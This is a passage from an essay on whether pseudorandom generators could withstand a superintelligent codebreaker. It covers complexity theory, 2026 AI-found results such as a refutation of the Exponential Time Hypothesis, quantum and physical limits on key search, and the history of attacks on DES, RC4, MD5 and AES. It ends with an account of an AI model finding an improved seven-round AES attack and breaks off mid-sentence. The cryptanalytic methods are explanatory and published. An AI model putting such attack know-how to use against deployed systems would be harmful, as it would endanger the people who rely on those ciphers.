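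In the other direction, a short program can always produce a generator's output, because the program needs to contain only the generator and the seed. An algorithm that could compute the complexity could therefore tell the output from coin tosses. But outputs much longer than the seed make up a tiny fraction of all strings of their length, so an algorithm could be wrong about every one of them and still be right about nearly all strings. Liu and Pass solved this problem with a generator that adds only a few bits to its seed, and whose outputs are common enough that an algorithm wrong about all of them would no longer be right about nearly all strings.

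These theorems give no direct evidence that one-way functions exist. They do make it harder to believe that the candidates now in use are all weak for unrelated reasons, because without one-way functions there would have to be a fast and nearly perfect way to find the shortest description of a random string. People have long looked for better data compression and have found no such method. But most of them wanted to shorten ordinary files, while the theorem concerns the last few bits of strings that barely shorten at all.

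### Why secure generators make hardness hard to prove

The usual way to prove that a function is hard to compute is to find a property that it has and that no easily computed function has. *Natural Proofs* (Razborov and Rudich, 1997) showed that the properties used in the known proofs of this type nearly always met two other conditions. A fairly fast algorithm could check for the property, given the full table of a function's values, and a good share of random functions had it.

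A property like that can be used to distinguish pseudorandom functions from truly random ones. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali's construction turns a generator into a pseudorandom function, which is easy to compute and so lacks the property, while truly random functions often have it. A function with 30-bit inputs has a table of about a billion entries. Even if the number of steps needed to check the property is the square of the table's size, that is 2^60 steps, compared with 2^256 to try every key if the key has 256 bits. If pseudorandom functions are as strong as cryptographers believe, no such property exists, and no proof of this type can show that an NP problem needs more than polynomially many logic gates.

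Secure generators, then, would explain why proofs of hardness are so scarce. As of 2022, the best general lower bound proved for an explicit function was Li and Yang's, at about 3.1n gates for n input bits, or some 400 gates for a 128-bit input. The long failure to prove P ≠ NP is what we would expect if generators are secure. It therefore shouldn't count as evidence against them, but it can't count as evidence for them either, because P ≠ NP could also be unproved because it is false.

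The barrier does not apply to every argument. Diagonalization, for example, builds a function that disagrees with each fast algorithm in turn, and it needs no property that random functions share. But Baker, Gill and Solovay showed in *Relativizations of the P =? NP Question* (1975) that diagonalization alone cannot settle P versus NP.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis fails

In October 2026 AI systems refuted one of the main beliefs about how hard NP problems are. The belief concerns 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem that asks whether n true-or false variables can be set so that every clause in a list is true. Each clause contains three variables, as in "a or b or not c". Trying every setting takes 2^n steps. Better algorithms had reduced this to about 1.307^n, which is still exponential.

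The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, holds that there is some constant c > 0 for which every algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps. It is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP, since 3-SAT could take 2^√n steps and still lie outside P. As Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm solves 3-SAT, and also the versions with longer clauses, in a number of steps that grows like

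2^O(n · log log n / √log n),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c. Anthropic reached a similar result independently, in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model found the core of that algorithm on 16 October without human input, in 14 million tokens of output, or about as much text as a hundred novels. Both companies supplied computer-checked proofs.

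The fraction shrinks extremely slowly. If we set the hidden constant to 1 and take logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 at 65,536 variables, which means no gain over trying everything. It reaches one half only at 2^256 variables, not far short of the number of atoms in the observable universe. The actual algorithm is even worse. Szeider calculated from the paper's own parameters, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the better of its two versions is plain exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. This makes it a clear example of a galactic algorithm. Fortnow expects, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that no version of it will ever beat the programs people already use for such problems.

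Even a much better algorithm of this kind might not help the smuggler. To turn a key search into a 3-SAT formula, one writes the cipher as a circuit of logic gates and gives each gate a variable. A gate g that outputs "a and b" becomes three clauses, "a or not g", "b or not g" and "g or not a or not b". AES with a 128-bit key takes roughly 30,000 gates, so the formula has roughly 30,000 variables, even though the 128 key bits determine all the others. A 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(cn) steps for n variables beats trying all 2^128 keys only if c is below 128/30,000, or about 0.004. At 30,000 variables, OpenAI's formula with the constant set to 1 gives about 2^30,000.

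Fortnow makes the same point about other NP problems. The algorithm doesn't improve on known methods for the travelling salesman problem, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Solving every NP problem in subexponential time would require a 3-SAT algorithm that takes 2^(n^o(1)) steps, and the new one is far slower.

Some candidate one-way functions do lose some security in theory. In one, each output bit is the majority of five chosen input bits. If an output bit is 1, at most two of its five inputs are 0, so any three of them must include a 1. That gives ten clauses of three variables each, with no new variables. Inverting the function is therefore a 3-SAT problem on the n input bits, which the new algorithm solves in fewer than 2^(cn) steps for any c > 0, once n is large enough. The algorithm also breaks every generator whose circuit has only a fixed number of gates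 per seed bit this fast, so such generators cannot have fully exponential security. Breaking them could still take 2^√n steps, which is far more than any polynomial and so enough for all the theorems about asymptotic security.

Goldberg, a computer scientist at Oxford, says in Science Official's *OpenAI Claims AI Disproved 30-Year-Old Computer Science Assumption* (2026) that the result has no direct impact on P versus NP and isn't progress towards solving it. This seems mathematically right, but the refutation should still lower trust in expert opinion about which algorithms exist. Fedor Fomin, who wrote a textbook on the subject, told the same outlet that nobody he knew had expected the refutation. People believed the hypothesis mainly because decades of searching had produced no counterexample, and the case for one-way functions rests largely on the same kind of evidence. One difference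 is that cryptanalysts have been looking for attacks that work at the input sizes used in practice, where the new algorithm is useless.

### VP ≠ VNP

A month later, another result pointed the other way. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed in the 1970s.

The determinant and the permanent are two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up products that take one entry from each row and column, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A 20-by-20 table has about 2.4 × 10^18 such products. The minus signs allow so much cancellation that a computer can find its determinant with a few thousand multiplications, while the best known methods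 for the permanent of an n-by-n table take about 2^n steps.

VP contains the families of polynomials that reasonably small algebraic circuits can compute using only additions and multiplications. VNP contains sums of exponentially many such polynomials, and the permanent is one of its hardest members. *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow, Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the new bound from Anthropic's proof, which shows that an algebraic circuit for the permanent of an n-by-n table needs at least 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) operations, a number that grows faster than any polynomial in n. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3, according to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

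A bound that grows faster than any polynomial can still be very small at particular table sizes. With the constant set to 1, Anthropic's bound for a 256-by-256 table is 2^16, or 65,536 operations, which is the number of entries in the table. For a table with n rows, the bound reaches n^3 only when n is about 134 million.

This doesn't make any generator safer. An algebraic circuit can't read the individual bits of a number or use them to choose its next step, and an attack on AES would do both constantly. To illustrate how different the two settings are, Fortnow points out that deciding whether a simple logical formula can ever be true is NP-complete, while plugging in random numbers is enough to test whether an algebraic circuit computes anything other than zero. VP ≠ VNP doesn't even imply its closest counterpart for ordinary logic circuits, which is itself weaker than the claim that NP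 problems need large circuits.

The permanent is about as hard to compute on average as in the worst case, a property cryptographers would love to find in an NP-complete problem. The permanent of an n-by-n table A can be found by picking a random table R and computing the permanents of A + R, A + 2R and so on, modulo a large prime. Each of these tables looks random by itself. Their permanents lie on a curve of degree n, so n + 1 of them determine the curve, which also gives the permanent of A. An algorithm that handled nearly all random tables would therefore handle every table. But the port authority can't build its schedule on permanents, because they would be as hard for it to compute as for the smuggler.

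Kabanets and Impagliazzo (2004) showed in *Derandomizing Polynomial Identity Tests Means Proving Circuit Lower Bounds* that a lower bound of this sort gives a limited generator, which can replace the random numbers in the zero test above. But the generator fools only algebraic tests and may take longer to run than the tests it fools, so it is no use for keeping secrets.

The proofs matter more for their method. According to Aaronson, both end in a diagonalization, which should be how they avoid the natural-proofs barrier. Fortnow agrees that VP ≠ VNP is a major step but doesn't see a technique in it that could handle the full power of ordinary computation.

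### How close a proof might be

Before October, Aaronson was 97 per cent confident that P ≠ NP. The failure of the Exponential Time Hypothesis that month lowered his confidence to 95 per cent, and the November result that VP ≠ VNP raised it to 96. The corresponding odds are about 32 to 1, 19 to 1 and 24 to 1. By his estimates, then, the October result was moderate evidence for P = NP, and the November result offset less than half of that evidence.

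A day after giving these figures, Aaronson wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt, for the first time, that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. The immediate cause was another OpenAI result, on how the number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows with n. The school method takes about n^3 steps. In October OpenAI had found a method that takes about n^(9/4), and it had now proved that no method can do better. Aaronson had never expected a proof that matrix multiplication takes noticeably more than n^2 steps to be much easier than a proof of P ≠ NP. The same post predicts that some of the coming algorithms will break cryptosystems now in use, and reports, from several sources but without details, that AI laboratories already have unpublished results in that area.

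Fortnow, writing on 3 December, when the problem was still open, also believes that P ≠ NP but expects no proof in this lifetime, by a human or a machine. Such a proof would have to rule out every fast algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network, and researchers can't yet explain why the networks they already have work so well. Fortnow compares using language models on the problem to having many cavemen work together to reach the moon. A reader replied that AI may soon do centuries' worth of mathematics in months, and that the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, which also required ruling out infinitely many possibilities, was proved after centuries.

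The reader has the stronger argument, at least about a superintelligence. Fortnow argues from how much remains to be done, which in 2026 has been a poor guide to how long it takes. In November Fortnow had admitted giving up on predicting what AI would prove next.

### What each answer would mean for a 128-bit seed

Suppose that P = NP and that the algorithm is practical, solving a formula with n variables in n^3 steps. The AES formula has 30,000 variables, so each of the 128 questions would take 2.7 × 10^13 steps. Answering all of them would take about ten days on a single 4 GHz core, or a quarter of an hour on a thousand cores. A 256-bit key would slow the attack only a little, and switching to another generator of similar size would help no more than that.

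Even then, the authority needs only four bits a day, so it could use a generator that takes 10^12 gate operations to produce them, or about four minutes of computing. The smuggler's formula would then have about 10^12 variables, and the algorithm would need 10^36 steps, or about 2^120. Rolling dice would be safer, because the generator would work only until someone found a faster algorithm or a way to avoid most of the formula, and a superintelligent cryptanalyst would be looking for both.

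If P = NP but the best algorithm takes n^100 steps, solving the AES formula would take about 2^1,487 steps, and trying every key would remain the better attack. The former NIST cryptographer Nicky Mouha points out in Basu and Sabin's *AI's assault on the impossible* (2026) that almost all cryptography would then be breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. If P = NP, an algorithm that Levin described in 1973 already solves every NP problem in polynomial time. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks every solution they propose. But if the fast program it needs is 1,000 bits long, the search takes about 2^1,000 times as long as running that program alone.

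Later improvements might make an impractical algorithm practical. The first fast method proved to recognise every prime number, found in 2002, took about n^12 steps for an n-digit number, and others reduced this to about n^6 within a few years. If P = NP were proved, it would be rash to trust any generator for decades just because the first algorithm was slow.

A proof that P ≠ NP would rule out Algorithmica in its strict form but leave the other four worlds open, and in two of them, Heuristica and Pessiland, the smuggler still wins. The proof might also establish very little about formulas of ordinary size. If its bound were as weak as Anthropic's for the permanent, again with the constant set to 1, it would guarantee only that a formula with 30,000 variables needs at least 2^37 steps in the worst case, which a single processor core can run in about half a minute.

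To reassure the authority, a proof would have to show that distinguishing one particular generator's output from random bits takes an infeasible number of steps when the generator's 128-bit or 256-bit seed is chosen at random. A superintelligence that could find new attacks might also be able to find such a proof, which would help the defender more than any result on P versus NP.

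## What computing power can do without a better algorithm

Nobody has proved that any generator in use would withstand a superintelligent cryptanalyst. But there are proven limits on what an attacker can achieve by trying seeds one after another without using anything about how the generator works, and these limits also apply to a superintelligence.

### Searching a black box

In the black-box model, an attacker can feed inputs to a function and read the outputs but cannot look inside. Suppose the function outputs "yes" for one randomly chosen k-bit key and "no" for all the others. Each "no" rules out one key and leaves the rest equally likely, so a more intelligent attacker cannot make better guesses. After q different tries, the chance of having found the key is q/2^k.

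The smuggler's version of this function checks whether a candidate seed matches the inspections so far. For AES in counter mode, the seed is the AES key.

Extra computers speed up the search for a key in proportion to their number. Valsorda, in *Quantum Computers Are Not a Threat to 128-bit Symmetric Keys*, gives the example of a 64-bit key and a processor that tests one key every 5 nanoseconds. One processor needs nearly 3,000 years, but 65,536 of them need 16 days. All the Bitcoin mining hardware in the world would take about 9 billion years to try every 128-bit key, according to *Contrary to popular superstition, AES 128 is just fine*.

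### Grover's quantum search

A quantum computer needs only about 2^(k/2) tests, using an algorithm from Grover (1996), in *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*. It can hold all the keys at once in a superposition, in which each key has a number called an amplitude. The square of the amplitude is the probability of getting that key when someone reads out the result. Amplitudes can be negative, which probabilities can't, and the algorithm depends on this:

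1. Give every key the same amplitude.
2. Run the test on the whole superposition and reverse the sign of the amplitude of the key that passes.
3. Reflect every amplitude about the average, so that one lying below the average ends up the same distance above it. The right key is now far below the average, because its amplitude is negative, so it ends up far above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about (π/4) × 2^(k/2) times, then read out a key.

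The toy generator had sixteen seeds, and after five inspections only seed 8 fitted. Each seed starts with amplitude 1/4. Reversing the sign of seed 8 brings the average down to about 0.219, and the reflection then raises seed 8 to 0.688 and lowers the others to 0.188. Further rounds go like this:

| Rounds | Amplitude of seed 8 | Chance of reading out seed 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 6% |
| 1 | 0.688 | 47% |
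| 2 | 0.953 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.980 | 96% |
| 4 | 0.763 | 58% |

An attacker using Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, to find a 4-bit key should stop after three rounds, because a fourth would lower the chance of success. Ordinary trial and error would take eight or nine tries on average. For a 128-bit key, Grover's algorithm takes about 1.4 × 10^19 rounds, compared with an average of 1.7 × 10^38 ordinary tries.

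### Why no quantum search does better

A quantum computer can test every key at once in superposition, but reading out the result after one test gives a random key. Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues proved in *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing* (1996) that no quantum program can find a k-bit key with substantially fewer than 2^(k/2) black-box tests.

A quantum program can be run twice, once with a box that answers "yes" only to some key y and once with a box that always answers "no". It can find y only if the two runs end in clearly different states. The runs start in the same state, and each test increases the distance between them by at most twice the amplitude that the program has put on y. The squares of the amplitudes add up to 1 over all 2^k keys, so a typical key has an amplitude of at most about 1/2^(k/2), and each test adds at most about 2/2^(k/2) to the distance. The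 chance of success grows as the square of the distance, so after q tests it is at most about 4q²/2^k, which stays tiny until q gets close to 2^(k/2).

*Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal* (Zalka, 1997) sharpened the result by showing that, for any number of tests up to the best stopping point, Grover's algorithm gives the highest chance of success that quantum mechanics allows. A superintelligent cryptanalyst therefore could not reach the same chance of success with fewer tests.

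These theorems cover only attackers who treat the function as a black box, but AES is a published algorithm whose structure anyone can study. Bennett and colleagues stress that quantum computers might still solve NP problems quickly by some other method. Shor's quantum algorithm for factoring is far faster than Grover's search because it exploits structure in the problem. For the full AES, *Quantum-Aware Key Rank for Side-Channel Attacks evaluation* (2026) reports that no structural quantum attack beats plain search by a meaningful margin.

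### Why many quantum computers help so little

A Grover search takes time proportional to the square root of the number of keys. To finish in half the time, each machine can search only a quarter of the keys, so the attacker needs four machines. In general, a search that is S times faster needs S² machines, as Sarah D. and Peter C. (2024) explain in *On the practical cost of Grover for AES key recovery*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Zalka proved that no other way of dividing the work is more efficient. *Asymptotic bounds on quantum partial search algorithm and its applications* (2026) finds that a straightforward method of searching for part of the key first is no better than the existing parallel schemes.

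Valsorda assumes a quantum computer that performs one gate per microsecond and an AES circuit that needs 232 gates in a row. On those figures, a single machine would take about 100 million years to find a 128-bit key. To finish in ten years, an attacker would need 140 trillion machines with 724 error-corrected qubits each. The quantum state has to survive for the whole run, so these machines, unlike ordinary computers, could not save their work and restart after a fault.

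NIST and its German counterpart still recommend 128-bit AES keys. That seems right for any attacker with foreseeable hardware, but a superintelligence might design better hardware. Even with a circuit that tested a key using a single gate, which is impossible, the ten-year search would need more than two billion machines. Faster gates would help much more, because the number of machines needed falls with the square of gate speed. Gates a thousand times faster would cut that number by a factor of a million, to about 140 million.

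NIST's most extreme assumption is a quantum computer with atom-sized parts and signals travelling at the speed of light, which could perform 2^96 consecutive gates in a thousand years. With the AES circuit that Sarah D. and Peter C. use, one such machine would find a 128-bit key in little more than an hour if it made no errors. The safety of a 128-bit key against quantum search therefore depends on how fast and reliable quantum computers can be made.

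### The energy needed to try every key

Energy may set a firmer limit on computations that erase bits. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing a bit, which means resetting it to 0 whatever its previous value, must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Experiments have confirmed the prediction, according to *On Landauer's principle and bound for infinite systems* (2017).

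At room temperature, about 300 K, erasing one bit releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat. A computer that erases just one bit for each of 2^128 keys must therefore release at least about 10^18 joules, roughly 1 per cent of the electricity the world generates in a year, so this thermodynamic limit alone would hardly protect a 128-bit key.

A computer running at 3 K, about the temperature of empty space, would need about 3 × 10^54 joules to search 2^256 keys, assuming one bit erasure per key. (Cooling it further would use more energy than it saved.) The Sun gives off about 10^34 joules a year, so the search would use up its output for about 3 × 10^20 years.

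Real chips use far more energy than this limit. Switching one logic gate takes between 10^-16 and 10^-13 joules, according to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), which is at least 35,000 times Landauer's minimum at room temperature. Testing one AES key takes about 30,000 gates. Even at the low end of that energy range, trying every 128-bit key would take 10^27 joules, or about nine million years of the world's electricity. The Sun puts out that much energy in less than three seconds, so the obstacle is how little energy people control.

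### Computing without erasing

Bruce Schneier's book *Applied Cryptography* popularized the argument from erasure among programmers. In *septillion operations per second*, a message to a cryptography mailing list, Goldberg (2001) objected that the argument is wrong because a computer doesn't have to erase anything.

Goldberg was right, because Charles Bennett had shown in 1973 that any computation can be rewritten as a series of reversible steps. To test a key this way, a computer runs AES forwards, records whether the output matches, and then runs AES backwards to clear its workspace. Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* that running slowly enough can, in principle, make the heat released per step as small as one likes. Quantum gates are already reversible, so the argument doesn't apply to Grover's algorithm either.

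Errors bring back some of the energy use that reversible computing avoids. Lloyd points out in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer has to get rid of the information in its errors, which takes at least kT ln 2 of energy for each wrong bit. Suppose a reversible computer makes one error in ten billion gates and uses 60,000 gates per key, counting the backward run. At 3 K, correcting its errors during a search of 2^256 keys would take about 2 × 10^49 joules, more than the Sun's total output over 10^15 years. This figure is rough, since nobody knows how low error rates could go, and Bennett describes the thermodynamics of error correction as a subject in its infancy.

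Reversible computing is also subject to a speed limit. Margolus and Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a physical system's energy limits how many distinct states it can pass through per second. Adding one joule to a computer can raise its speed by at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second, however it is built.

Lloyd uses this kind of limit to calculate that a one-kilogram computer could perform 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second if all its mass were available as energy. At one operation per key, it would try 2^128 keys in under a trillionth of a second, but 2^256 keys would take 7 × 10^18 years, about 500 million times the age of the universe. Its memory would resemble a thermonuclear explosion, and even at an error rate of one in ten billion, it would have to give off heat about as fast as the Sun does.

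A computer made of ordinary matter that stores one bit per atom could perform perhaps 10^40 operations per second per kilogram. If testing a key takes 30,000 operations, a one-kilogram computer would try all 128-bit keys in about 17 minutes. A computer with the mass of the Earth would need nearly two billion years to try all 256-bit keys.

### 128 bits or 256

No realistic machine could find a 256-bit key by ordinary search, although the universe as a whole has enough computing capacity to do so. Lloyd estimates in *Computational capacity of the universe* that all the matter in the universe could have performed about 10^120 operations since the Big Bang, far more than the 2^256, or roughly 10^77, possible keys.

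Quantum search comes closer to being feasible than classical search. Sarah D. and Peter C. estimate that finding a 256-bit key in a thousand years, at the most extreme speed NIST considers, would take between 2^117 and 2^122 physical qubits, depending on how often the qubits fail. At one atom per qubit, that is 17 to 400 million tonnes of matter, about the mass of a large hill. The lower figure assumes one error in a million steps. At that rate, even if correcting each error released only Landauer's minimum heat, the machines running at room temperature would together give off about three times as much heat as the Sun. I know of no law of physics that forbids this, but anyone able to build it would have easier ways to learn which warehouse the inspectors will visit.

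Valsorda argues against moving everyone to 256-bit keys, because the work would distract from replacing the public-key schemes that quantum computers do threaten. This is good advice for the internet as a whole, but the port authority has only one generator to set up and is worried about an attacker whose hardware nobody can forecast. AES uses 14 rounds with a 256-bit key instead of the 10 it uses with a 128-bit key, and the extra computation is trivial at four bits a day.

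The longer key also helps when there are many targets. Suppose a trillion generators with different 128-bit seeds all start by encrypting the number 0, and an attacker wants to break any one of them. The attacker can check each trial key against all trillion outputs at once, so the search takes about 2^88 tries instead of 2^128. With 256-bit seeds, it would still take about 2^216.

If the authority uses a random 256-bit seed, a superintelligent cryptanalyst gains practically nothing by searching faster. It has to find structure in the generator that lets it skip nearly all the possible seeds, or exploit a weakness outside the mathematics, such as a seed that was never properly random.

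## Attacks on the ciphers and hash functions that generate the bits

An attacker who cannot search for the seed has to find a flaw in the generator, usually in AES, ChaCha20 or a hash function such as SHA-256. People trust these algorithms because expert codebreakers have tried for decades to break them and failed. In 2026, AI systems also began looking for flaws in them.

### How a cipher mixes its input

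AES writes its 128-bit input as a square of 16 bytes and puts it through the same simple procedure, a round, at least ten times. Each round has four steps:

1. Replace every byte with its entry in a fixed public table, the S-box.
2. Shift the rows of the square by different amounts, so that the bytes of each column end up in four different columns.
3. Mix each column, so that each new byte depends on all four old ones.
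4. Combine the square with 128 bits derived from the key by exclusive-or, which flips a bit wherever the key has a 1.

Changing one input byte changes four bytes after one round and all sixteen after two.

The S-box is essential because the other steps only move bits around and combine them by exclusive-or. Without it, every output bit would be the parity of certain input and key bits, and an attacker who knew one input and its output could work out every later output with simple algebra.

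### Following a difference through the rounds

Differential cryptanalysis is the main way to attack a cipher of this kind. The attacker encrypts many pairs of inputs that differ in a chosen way and looks for output differences that appear more often than they would by chance. Combining two bytes with the same key byte doesn't change the difference between them, so if they differed in one bit before, they still differ in that bit afterward. The attacker can also calculate how shifting and mixing change a difference, so only the S-box introduces uncertainty.

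Present, a standard cipher for cheap devices, has an S-box with only sixteen entries. Here is what it does to every pair of inputs that differ in the last bit:

| Inputs | Outputs | Output difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0000, 0001 | 1100, 0101 | 1001 |
| 0010, 0011 | 0110, 1011 | 1101 |
| 0100, 0101 | 1001, 0000 | 1001 |
| 0110, 0111 | 1010, 1101 | 0111 |
| 1000, 1001 | 0011, 1110 | 1101 |
| 1010, 1011 | 1111, 1000 | 0111 |
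| 1100, 1101 | 0100, 0111 | 0011 |
| 1110, 1111 | 0001, 0010 | 0011 |

Only four of the fifteen possible output differences occur, each in a quarter of the cases. An attacker who knows only the difference between the inputs can therefore guess the output difference correctly one time in four.

To cross several rounds, the attacker chains such guesses into a trail. If a trail passes through ten S-boxes and each guess is right a quarter of the time, about one pair in a million follows it to the end. Present encrypts 64-bit blocks, and a random scrambling would produce any particular 64-bit difference only about once in 2^64 pairs, so a few million pairs would reveal the pattern. To find the key, the attacker guesses the few key bits needed to undo part of the last round, undoes it for all the pairs, and counts how often the predicted difference appears. It appears far more often when the guessed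 key bits are right.

Designers defend against this by forcing every trail through many S-boxes. Every output difference in the table contains at least two 1s, so a single changed bit always becomes two or more, and these go to different S-boxes in the next round. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, proved that any trail across four of its rounds passes through at least 25 S-boxes. The guess at each S-box is right at most once in 64, so a pair follows the whole trail with probability at most 2^-150. Only 2^127 pairs of blocks have any given difference, so even an attacker who had all of them would not expect to find one that followed the trail.

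Many trails can lead from the same input difference to the same output difference. Later proofs covered all the trails together and still limited the probability to about 2^-113 for four or more rounds, averaged over independent random round keys. AES derives its round keys from a single key, so the proofs don't apply to it exactly. The port authority's generator uses one AES block every 32 days, so the smuggler sees about eleven blocks a year, which make 55 pairs. A plain differential attack on that little data is hopeless for any attacker, however intelligent. A superintelligent cryptanalyst would need a different kind of attack that works from a few blocks.

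### The security margin

Cryptanalysts who cannot break a cipher usually attack a version with fewer rounds. *Too Much Crypto* (Aumasson, 2020) defines the security margin as the difference between the number of rounds in the real design and the number known to be insufficient. By convention, a method that needs fewer steps than trying every key counts as an attack, even if nobody could ever run it.

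Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026), in *CryptanalysisBench*, collected the best attacks known before July 2026 on several widely studied ciphers:

| Cipher | Key length | Rounds in full | Rounds attacked | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128 | 128 bits | 10 | 7 | 2^99 |
| ChaCha20 | 256 bits | 20 | 7 | 2^148 |
| Speck-32/64 | 64 bits | 22 | 14 | 2^61 |
| Simon-32/64 | 64 bits | 32 | 23 | 2^62 |
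| Present-80 | 80 bits | 31 | 29 | 2^79 |

A more demanding attack works on seven and a half rounds of ChaCha. An attack on Present covers 29 of its 31 rounds, but it is barely faster than trying all 2^80 keys and needs about 95 per cent of all possible blocks as data.

The work an attack takes rises steeply with each added round, so counting rounds can make a cipher's security margin look thinner than it is. The best attacks on AES take about 2^16 steps for five rounds, 2^40 for six and 2^99 for seven. The only attacks on all ten rounds with a single unknown key are, on paper, about four times faster than trying every key. One takes 2^126.18 steps and 2^88 known blocks, and Aumasson judges that in practice it would take more work than trying every key.

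### Designs that failed

DES, the American standard cipher from 1977, shows that secret knowledge can be more than a decade ahead of published research. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. Their attack on all 16 rounds needed 2^47 chosen plaintexts, which are inputs that the attacker selects and has encrypted. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that the team had known the technique in 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. IBM had kept this secret after talks with the National Security Agency (NSA), America's codebreaking service.

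Even these designers had not prepared for linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It looks for sums of input, output and key bits that are even numbers slightly more than half the time. The attack needed 2^43 known plaintexts for DES, and Matsui used it to recover a key the next year. DES was retired because its 56-bit key was short enough to find by trial and error, not because of either technique.

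RC4, which Ron Rivest designed in 1987, failed as a pseudorandom generator. It uses its key to shuffle a list of the numbers from 0 to 255, whose positions also run from 0 to 255. To produce a byte, it moves a pointer one place along the list, adds the number it finds there to a second pointer, and swaps the numbers at the two pointers. It then adds those two numbers and outputs whatever stands at that position. (All sums start again from 0 after 255.)

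In 2001 Itsik Mantin and Shamir noticed that the second byte of output is 0 twice as often as it should be. Suppose position 2 of the shuffled list holds 0, and position 1 holds some number X other than 2. For the first byte, the second pointer moves to position X, and the swap puts X there. For the second byte, the first pointer moves to position 2, which holds 0, so the second pointer stays at position X. The swap puts X at position 2 and 0 at position X. The two swapped numbers add up to X, so the generator outputs what is at position X, which is 0.

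This happens for about one key in 256, and about as many other keys give a 0 by chance. Among 2,048 random keys, about 16 therefore give a 0 in second place, compared with 8 for a good generator. If the port authority used a new RC4 key every month, its third pick would be the first warehouse 6.6 per cent of the time instead of 6.25, which would barely help a smuggler. The bias was a bigger problem for web browsers, because they sent the same passwords and login cookies under millions of different keys. In 2013 researchers showed how to recover such text from this and similar biases, and two years later the internet's standards body banned RC4 from secure web connections. Although the flaw can be explained in a paragraph, outsiders took seven years to publish it after RC4's design leaked in 1994.

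The hash functions MD5 and SHA-1 failed in another way. A collision is a pair of different inputs with the same hash, and finding one should be infeasible if the hash function is secure. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues announced collisions in MD5 in 2004. They used a form of differential cryptanalysis in which a small difference between two messages cancels out by the end of the computation. Because a hash function has no secret key, they could see every intermediate value and adjust the messages so that the difference cancelled. The Flame spyware later used an MD5 collision to pass as genuine Microsoft software. In 2005 Wang's group described a similar attack on SHA-1, and in 2017 researchers in Amsterdam and at Google used a refined version to produce an actual collision, with an amount of computation close to the 2005 estimate.

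Collisions would not help the smuggler, who faces a hidden state and cannot choose the inputs. Aumasson expects that nobody will ever find a practical way to invert even MD5. Serious weaknesses in MD5 appeared eight years before the first collision, and SHA-1's users had twelve years to replace it. Those gaps reflect the pace of human research and the cost of computing. But a superintelligent cryptanalyst might go from first weakness to working attack in days, and a smuggler would have no reason to publish the weakness or the attack.

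### AES since 2001

Daemen and Rijmen's 1998 submission described an attack on six rounds of AES that took 2^72 steps. By 2000, others had cut this to 2^44 and could attack seven rounds of the versions with longer keys. Seven rounds is still the record for AES-128. Breaking five rounds took 2^21.5 steps in 2018 and 2^16.5 in 2019, so researchers were still improving attacks on versions with fewer rounds but were not extending them to more rounds.

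The largest surprise came in 2009, when researchers attacked the full AES-256 in about 2^99.5 steps, using messages encrypted under four keys with a particular mathematical relation between them. The authority can prevent this attack by choosing every seed independently at random. But the 256-bit version had a weakness of this kind that the 128-bit version lacked, and researchers found it eight years after AES became a standard.

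### The Claude Mythos Preview attacks

In July 2026 Anthropic published cryptographic attacks found by Claude Mythos Preview, a model not yet released to the public. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the AES result came about. A researcher built software that let the model propose ideas and test them experimentally, then asked it to improve on the best attacks on AES. At first the model reported that there was nothing to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend not to try because they assume the problem is impossible, and the model rewrote the software to look for new ideas.

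The researcher then asked for seven rounds. Over the next three days, he or she sent only three more substantive messages, all telling the model to aim for publishable research. The model found the key idea at the end of those three days and spent a few more days refining it. It wrote a billion tokens in all, about as much text as seven thousand novels, which cost about $100,000.

The attack improves a known method called meet-in-the-middle. The attacker tabulates in advance the patterns that the middle rounds can produce, guesses parts of the key to undo the outer rounds, and looks for the result in the table. In the earlier version, one stage had to try 256 values and look up each one. The model devised a fingerprint, which it called a Möbius Bridge, that is the same for all 256 values, so one look-up is enough. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but further shortcuts made up for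 that. The final attack is 200 to 800 times faster than its predecessor.

The attack on seven-round AES still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts. A machine that encrypted a billion blocks a second would take about 10^15 years to produce them, and producing them is more work than the rest of the attack. Researchers already had a version that needs only 2^97 plaintexts and 2^99 steps, so the total computation has not gone down. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* (2026) reports that the whole attack worked in Anthropic's tests on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key. Anthropic could test it on full-size seven-round AES only by leaving out the two infeasible stages, and that partial attack recovered all 50 planted keys.

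Two other results went much further:

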